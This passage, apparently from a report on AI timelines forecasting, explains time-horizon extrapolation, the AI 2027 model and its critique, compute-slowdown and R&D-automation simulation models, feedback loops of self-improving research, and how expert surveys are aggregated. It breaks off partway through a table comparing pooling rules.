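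He endorsed none of them and did not regard them as equally likely. The data have already ruled out the first two, which projected dates in mid-2026. A threshold of 1.5 work-months is 250 hours at 80% success, and the top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview was only 55 hours at the easier standard of 50% success. The other four remain possible.

### How shrinking doubling times lead to infinity

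The accelerating curve in AI 2027 followed the same rule as the one in the opening example, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

S = T + 0.9T + 0.81T + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9S = S − T. Then 0.1S = T, and S = 10T. The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times, and reaches infinity, in ten times the first doubling time. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach infinity after 20T, and at 20% it would do so after 5T, so a modest change in this percentage moves the date by years.

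The horizon at any moment before that is

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/(10T))^6.58

The exponent is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.9. As t approaches 10T, the bracket approaches zero and H grows without limit. After that date, the formula gives no meaningful answer.

The starting horizon H₀ does not affect when the curve reaches infinity. AI 2027 used an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, so its basic curve reached infinity after 45 months, whether the first system could do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

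### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The group defined a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler version of the model extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes to the level a superhuman coder would need. One of the two main forecasters put that level at 1.5 months and the other, Eli Lifland, put it at ten years. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last, and most of the rest to an exponential. The model then sped up progress on every curve to represent AI's growing help with research, so even the exponential curve grew faster than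 exponentially.

titotal didn't object to the infinity as such. He accepted that a formula can be a useful approximation for a few years and break down later. His complaint was that the authors had little reason to choose this formula over other accelerating ones. They had fixed the 10% at a single value, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. He also questioned what the last stretch of the curve would mean in practice. With the central settings, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. He could not see what would cause such a jump, since computing power and the workforce would barely change in that time, and this part of the model did not include AI's help with research.

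AI Futures Project replied briefly in June 2025 and at length in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that doublings get easier because AI systems become more capable, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the date. A forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time. On a curve with a doubling time of five months when the horizon is 15 minutes, for example, the horizon would have been one millisecond about 29 years earlier. This answers the nanosecond objection. It also means that forecasters need a reason to think doublings get easier at longer horizons, and the group offered two.

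METR's original paper had made the first argument. If a system can do at least 80% of the tasks that people can do, however long the tasks are, its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point. This sounded absurd to titotal, who took an infinite horizon to mean a task that would take a person forever. As METR uses the term, it only requires that the success rate never falls below 80% as tasks get longer.

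The argument holds under that definition, but it is of little use for forecasting the next few years. Growth could stay exponential for a long time and become faster than exponential only when AI is close to matching people at everything. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is possible but thinks a gradual change is more likely.

The second argument is that moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, which helps with every long task. titotal had the opposite intuition, because AI systems learn from examples and there are many more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's.

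Neither side had measurements of how hard long tasks are relative to one another. Lifland tried to check the rule by estimating the difficulty of various jumps. When he compared the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks, his estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. When he compared jumps of weeks with jumps of years, the figure was 30%. He concluded that the formula accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he kept it because he had found no better formula that was equally simple.

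The critique also exposed a programming mistake. The model assumed that AI help made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI tools had once slowed research down. The code had interpolated the whole multiplier instead of only the part above 1, so halfway through the simulation, research ran 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting this mistake alone delayed the median arrival date by nine months.

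Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group made corrections prompted by another critic and a few of its own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The original distribution had not allowed for errors in its own construction, and correcting them moved the median by more than two years. The group also paid titotal $500, withdrew one argument for acceleration, and admitted that a widely shared graph had not come from the model.

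Titotal retracted his claim that the authors had left an important input out of their write-up. He also withdrew his view that a system with a thousand-year horizon would have to be superintelligent, after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to write.

Both sides agreed in the end that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for this curve. The authors still said they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%, because of the two conceptual arguments. Their probability is therefore mainly a judgement about what AI systems will eventually be like. That judgement may be good, but METR's data provide little support for it.

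The group also reconsidered the window. It started with a median doubling time of 4.5 months and by December was using 5.5 to 6. One check compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes with GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025. The doubling time is about seven months if measured from Sonnet's release in February. It is about five if measured from 1 April, the date the group gives for publishing its model, although the group itself calculated four. With only two data points, moving the starting date by five weeks changes the result by about a month and a half.

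### The case for a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's accelerating curve was a function of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The curve could therefore bend upwards against effective compute and still flatten in calendar time if computing power grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates the effects of such a slowdown.

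Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. In the second, algorithms improve through experiments that use compute E. The number β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ represents how much additional experiments help.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A grows at λ/β times the rate of E, and the model settles into this pattern within months when compute grows as fast as it has recently. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, the growth rate of the horizon is

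γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The researchers don't consider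 the evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a month-long horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. The delays are longer for harder targets because more of the required doublings fall in the slow period. If returns to compute diminish in the way the flattening suggests, the delay for even a week-long horizon grows from two years to seven.

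The 50% result changes if the projection starts from the higher point of February 2026. In the table of windows, all three dates for a work-month then fall before or near the beginning of 2028, so a slowdown that starts in 2028 would hardly affect them. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon and needs roughly seven doublings to reach a work-month. It would get there in late 2027 at the fastest of the three rates and at the end of 2029 at the slowest. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore not change the date on the fastest trend but could delay it by a long time on the slowest.

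The size of any delay also depends on whether algorithmic progress requires growing compute. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only 27%. In Whitfill and colleagues' model the reduction is 50%, because slower compute growth allows fewer additional experiments, which slows algorithmic progress too. Their estimate of that progress is very imprecise, at a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency per year with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

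The model leaves out research labour, whether human or AI, so it cannot represent a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own development without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%. That calculation holds workforce growth fixed. If AI systems did much of the research, the effective workforce could grow far faster, and horizons might keep growing quickly even as compute growth slowed.

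## Simulation models of what drives AI progress

A simulation model represents the causes of AI progress separately, while a curve fitted to past data extends their combined effect. A forecaster can therefore use a simulation to explore what happens if chip supply grows more slowly while AI systems take over more of the research. But the forecaster has to choose the equations and set values for many inputs that nobody has measured well.

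### From inputs to a trajectory

Most models of this kind contain the same loop. Researchers use computing power to find better algorithms. Better algorithms and more computing power produce more capable AI systems, which then do part of the research.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets out a version with only two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

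f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here S is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of compute. C is compute, L is human research labour, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. C × S is effective compute, which these models use as their measure of capability. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v sets how quickly automation rises with capability, and σ is the logistic function used in METR's horizon fits.

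A run starts in January 2026 and repeats the same steps. Effective compute determines f. People then work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Labour and compute determine how quickly S grows, and the larger S raises effective compute, which raises f again. Improvements get harder to find as software gets better, which slows this loop, and the exponent β sets how much harder they get.

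At the midpoints of METR's ranges, doubling labour speeds up research by 16%, and doubling compute speeds it up by 61%. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the remaining ones get 100 times as much labour, but research speeds up by less than a factor of three.

### What a Monte Carlo band covers

METR doesn't know the right values for these parameters, so it gives most of them a range. For example, it assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and that β lies between 0.3 and 1. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each parameter from its range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The resulting trajectories form a band. If a tenth of the runs reach a milestone by some date, that date is the milestone's 10th percentile. In METR's median run, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032.

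The ranges largely determine the band's width. For automation to rise from 50% to 99% of tasks, effective compute has to grow about a thousandfold at the fast end of METR's range for v and about 240-millionfold at the slow end. METR describes its ranges as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around.

But every run uses the same two equations, so automation always follows a logistic curve and never quite reaches 100%. Every run also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. The band therefore excludes the possibility that AI investment collapses in 2027, however likely that is.

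A Monte Carlo band covers only the uncertainty in the parameters that the modeller chose to vary, within a single model structure. Running more simulations smooths the band's edges but can't produce outcomes that the model's equations rule out.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the group's original AI 2027 timelines model with a much larger one. METR counts 33 parameters in the new model, compared with eight in its own. The main inputs are projections of the leading AI company's compute and workforce. Other parameters describe how much AI helps with coding, how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research, and how fast new ideas become harder to find.

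The model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, defined as a system that could replace all of a present-day AI company's programmers and do as much as they would without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's compute. After that, progress depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

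In METR's model, AI never does all of the research, but in the AI Futures Model the logistic curve for coding tops out at 105%, so AI reaches full automation at a definite level of capability. METR finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary and assumed the opposite in order to be conservative. Neither group had data to settle the question, because no AI system has yet come close to automating everything.

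### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model's date for the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute such a system requires. The December 2025 version estimated this by extending METR's time horizon trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. But nobody knew what that horizon was. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or it would have to be 100 years. Forecasters also disagreed about the shape of the trend.

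In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other anchors, its term for the trends used to estimate the required effective compute. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other is the leading AI company's revenue.

They explain the uplift method with a simple version in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

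The threshold matters fairly little here, since using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months. Today's uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027.

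A reader who commented on the update raised a more basic objection. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, and a large speed-up doesn't show that the AI could do the work without them.

For the revenue anchor, AI Futures Project fitted an exponential curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure from the research organisation Epoch AI. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. AI Futures Project extended the curve to the revenue they think a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on factors besides capability, such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

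Each author gives each anchor a weight, with uplift getting the most, and the model mixes the results. All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. However, the authors say they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift values. The anchors also share most of the model. Changing the anchor changes the estimate of how capable an Automated Coder has to be, but not the compute projections or the equations for research progress.

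### One model, three forecasts

The three authors use the same equations but choose their own parameter values, and then adjust the model's output for what they think it leaves out. These were their final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
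| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These ranges start within five months of one another but end 40 years apart. Someone who saw only Kokotajlo's range would conclude that the Automated Coder will almost certainly arrive by the early 2030s. Lifland, who helped build the same model, gives a one-in-ten chance that it will arrive in late 2070 or later.

Lifland moves his dates later mainly because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and because it assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, although a shortage of good data could slow progress. In December 2025, AI Futures Project reported that his adjustments had moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date was closer to the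 truth.

Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of a date after January 2035. Kokotajlo moved his dates only one month earlier, because of how AI 2027's predictions had fared, and narrowed his range slightly because the anchors agreed.

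Halstead also adjusted the model's estimate of how long it would take to get from an Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out automation of chip research, which could shorten the wait, so he set an upper limit chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. The model may also leave out research steps that can't happen in parallel, so in a quarter of the runs he set a minimum of six months. These numbers are judgements, but stating them separately lets a critic dispute the six-month minimum without rejecting the whole model.

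All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no delays from regulation, voluntary pauses or public opposition. AI Futures Project made this assumption explicit only in August 2026. Its documentation had previously implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the authors had assumed there would be none. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for an Automated Coder assumes no such delays, and would be later if it allowed for them.

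### When progress speeds itself up

What happens once AI does most of the research depends on two opposing effects. Better software provides more research labour, but further improvements become harder to find. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress describes both, if research labour takes the place of experimental compute:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^a

A is software efficiency, L is research labour, a is how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and b is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

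(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(a−b)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if a/b is greater than 1, falls if it is less than 1, and stays constant if it equals 1.

If b is 0.5 and a is 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. If a is 0.4 instead, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time. If the first doubling takes time T, a thousandfold improvement takes 7.5T in the first case and 14T in the second, and a billionfold improvement takes 13T and 97T. A reaches infinity after about 15T with a ratio of 1.2, but never does with a ratio of 0.8.

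Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version of this condition that also applies while people still do much of the research. Growth can sustain its own acceleration, with no increase in staff or compute, if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- **The return to research** is a/b for research effort as a whole, including experiments. If growth has been steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
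- **The response of capability to better algorithms** is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch index.
- **The response of research effort to capability** is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.

When the first two numbers are 1 and 6.5, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

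To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up in February 2025 and the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported by 2026. The index rose 16 points over the period they compare, which implies a speed-up of 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. But 9% is an average, and they expect the return from each additional point to keep rising. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but may be soon.

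This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. At that rate, if research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to 7%, and the same 9% is enough. Whitfill and colleagues gave an interval of 2-fold to 37-fold for annual algorithmic progress, which would put the threshold anywhere from 5% to 24%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

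Estimates of this kind fall on both sides of 1:

| Estimate | Strength of feedback | Growth without extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's model of progress after full coding automation | 1.56 and 2.77 | speeds up |
| AI Futures Model, median settings | about 0.8 | slows down |
| Cunningham and colleagues, current feedback | about 0.6 | slows down |
| The same, if algorithms improve tenfold a year | about 1.2 | speeds up |

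These figures measure slightly different things. AI 2027 used two values in different parts of its calculation, the AI Futures figure counts only improvements in research taste after full automation, and the last two rows describe feedback while people still do much of the work. But in each case, the kind of future the model projects depends on whether the number is above or below 1.

A median with a range is a fair summary of most parameters, because they only move a date. It is inadequate for the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one if the range includes 1, because doublings get shorter below 1 and longer above it. With median settings in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter. Reporting only the median leaves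 out this second possibility, which matters most for safety planning.

A ratio above 1 may not last either. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to almost nothing, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

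Another structural problem is that effective compute multiplies compute by software efficiency, which treats algorithms ten times as good as equivalent to ten times as many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so automated research on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop producing more capable systems. METR's model and the AI Futures Model both multiply the two quantities in every run, so neither model's band includes this case.

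### Letting investment respond

The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model both take future compute as given, but more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes this feedback. It combines a compute-based account of AI development with a model of automation and a model of economic growth in which investment responds to what AI can do. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive.

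*GATE* can therefore represent an investment boom that speeds up AI progress, which the AI Futures Model can include only if someone adds it to the compute projection by hand. The AI Futures Model represents coding and research taste in more detail. According to AI Futures Project, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. That date isn't directly comparable with one for the Automated Coder, because AGI is a broader milestone. The methods also differ, since *GATE* estimates the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain, while the AI Futures Model relies on current trends in AI.

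In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add together, so progress can accelerate even if the research loop's own strength is below 1. They expect the economy-wide loops to be slower, because building data centres takes longer than changing software. An economic loop already operates within individual AI companies, which can buy more chips as their revenue grows.

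### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs drive a model's result. The modeller changes one input, either holding the others fixed or drawing them at random as before, and records how far the result moves. METR did this for the median year in which AI does 99% of AI research. That year depended most on β, which controls how quickly software improvements get harder, and v, which controls how quickly automation rises with capability. The relative importance of labour and compute made little difference, because the model projects rapid growth in both.

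METR left time horizons out of its own model partly because the AI Futures Model was sensitive to how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The AI Futures Project later gave this sensitivity as a reason for adding anchors.

Changing one input at a time can miss how inputs interact. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, replacing the accelerating time horizon trend with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder milestone by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the exponential trend reached the milestone in 2030. The shape of the curve therefore mattered much less when the trend was fast.

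After trying several variations of its model, METR concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. A wall here means something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, with no breakthroughs and nothing new for companies to scale up. These exceptions cover most of the reasons a sceptic would give for expecting a later date. METR also doubts that the model can be tested on data from before 2026, because AI did too little of the research then for the model's main mechanism to show up.

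Testing a model's structure requires changing its equations, which is more work than changing a number. Modellers also may not think of the changes that matter most. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models, as other institutions already do for climate and macroeconomic models.

The AI Futures Project's revision of its AI 2027 model shows how much a forecast can depend on the model's equations. With median settings, a superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from reducing the effect of AI's help with research before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. Another year came from adding compute for experiments to the model. Updated parameter values and slower projected growth in compute and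 staff accounted for about a year each. The new model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

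## What expert elicitation measures

The AI Futures Model gives dates that its authors all adjusted by judgement, some of them by years, because they thought the equations left something out. Expert elicitation collects such judgements directly, usually from many people and without requiring them to build a model. It can draw on considerations that nobody has put into an equation. But the published date also depends on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers.

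### From a question to a curve

The organisers define a milestone and ask each person for a few points on their probability distribution over dates, such as the year by which they think the milestone is 50% likely to be reached. They then fit a curve to each person's points and merge the curves with an opinion pool, a rule for combining several probability distributions into one.

The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Their main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other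 half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three points. Two numbers generally can't match three points exactly, and some of the fits were poor. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that one respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Respondents never saw their curves, so they couldn't object. The poor fits had little effect on the merged distribution, which barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed through all three points.

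Grace and colleagues merged the curves by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each calendar year. In the 2023 survey, the merged curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

### One survey, several dates

The current round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, about 21 months before it published them.

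AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, compared with 15% in 2023. A low response rate matters only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions about AI risk are not especially likely to take part. It also compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

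A bigger problem is that, according to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to select invitees. These researchers see new systems before anyone else, but they also have a financial interest in AI, so including more of them might not make the forecast more accurate.

The survey also asks some respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment, but that can't explain the gap, because both definitions include the instruction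 to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon or plumber may make automation seem harder than thinking about "every task" does. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a century.

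Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the survey fixes the probabilities or the years. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so differences between the two groups of people can't explain the gap. The published figure of 2047, or 24 years away, is a compromise between the two results.

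Readers rarely learn about these alternatives. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation, six of which gave only the HLMI date. He recommends merging the answers to both questions, which puts the 50% date at 2073. A single date stops people from quoting whichever one suits them, but 2073 combines two inconsistent sets of answers, and it isn't clear that many researchers would endorse it.

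### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes experts such as computer scientists and economists, people from industry and policy research, members of the general public, and superforecasters, who are generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample each time and can observe only the change in the average.

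The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
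- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. All these dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought was only 80% likely. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date may be different people.

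HLMI is even more demanding than the panel's definition of AGI. It includes physical work, and it requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel allows them to be up to five times as expensive. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put HLMI at 2042, eight years before the panel's date for AGI. The two surveys had different respondents, and the panel's AGI has to be on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible. Even so, published AGI dates do not always get later as the milestones get harder.

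Unusually, the panel also counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that it exists. This lets the Forecasting Research Institute ask about things that no test measures, but panellists then have to predict one another's opinions. The institute once misreported a question of this type, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The corrected version of its *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that rapid progress best describes the state of AI. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, so the 23% isn't a probability of rapid progress.

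### Unsure experts and divided experts

The median date from a survey does not show whether experts are individually uncertain or disagree with one another. A survey could report a median of 2042 because every expert answered 2042 but was unsure by decades in either direction, or because confident experts gave answers ranging from 2030 to 2055. The first case suggests that nobody knows the date. In the second, some of the experts are badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out why they disagree.

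Some surveys publish little besides a median. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the aggregate forecast from the previous year's survey as the median of the forecasters' individual medians. For AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, that figure was 2030, which doesn't show how unsure each forecaster was or how much they disagreed.

A single person's uncertainty can be very wide. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The writer thinks the early dates could come true if AI speeds up its own development, and the late ones if computing power runs short or current methods hit a limit. Most of the probability he puts after 2045 allows for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also says he mostly defers to the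 AI Futures Project, so counting both forecasts would partly count the same opinion twice.

Disagreement between people is at least as large. Adamczewski merged the two milestones of the 2023 survey and found that a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. Sarma and colleagues report that the lower and upper quartiles of expert opinion on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were 30% and 81% for a question about AI and the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

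The error band on a survey chart usually shows how precisely the average was estimated, which is neither kind of uncertainty. Grace and colleagues published a 95% confidence interval around their average curve, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They attribute this to having nearly four times as many respondents, which let them estimate the average more precisely. The respondents did not agree more closely than before. With a million respondents, the band would almost vanish, even if half expected HLMI by 2030 and the rest after 2100.

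Framing effects make this distinction less clear, because some of the apparent disagreement in the survey comes from people who received different versions of a question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined rather than divided. Someone who would answer 2040 to one wording and 2057 to another doesn't have a single distribution that a better survey could uncover.

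### Pooling two experts

Suppose two experts each give a normal distribution for the year AGI arrives, one centred on 2032 and the other on 2052, both with a standard deviation of 4 years. A policymaker wants to know how likely AGI is by 2036.

The first expert thinks it is 84% likely, because 2036 is one standard deviation after the centre of her curve. The second gives it almost no chance, because 2036 is four standard deviations before the centre of his. Averaging their probabilities gives 42%.

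The policymaker could also average dates. The first expert reaches a probability of 50% in 2032 and the second in 2052, so the average is 2042. Doing the same for every other probability, which statisticians call averaging quantiles, produces a normal curve centred on 2042 with a standard deviation of 4 years. On that curve, 2036 is one and a half standard deviations before the mean, so the probability by that year is 7%.

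A third rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. This rule gives extreme opinions more influence, so the second expert's near-zero probability pulls the result down to 1%.

| Pooling rule | AGI by 2036 | Middle 80% of the distribution | AGI from 2040 to 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 42% | 2029 to 2055 | 2% |
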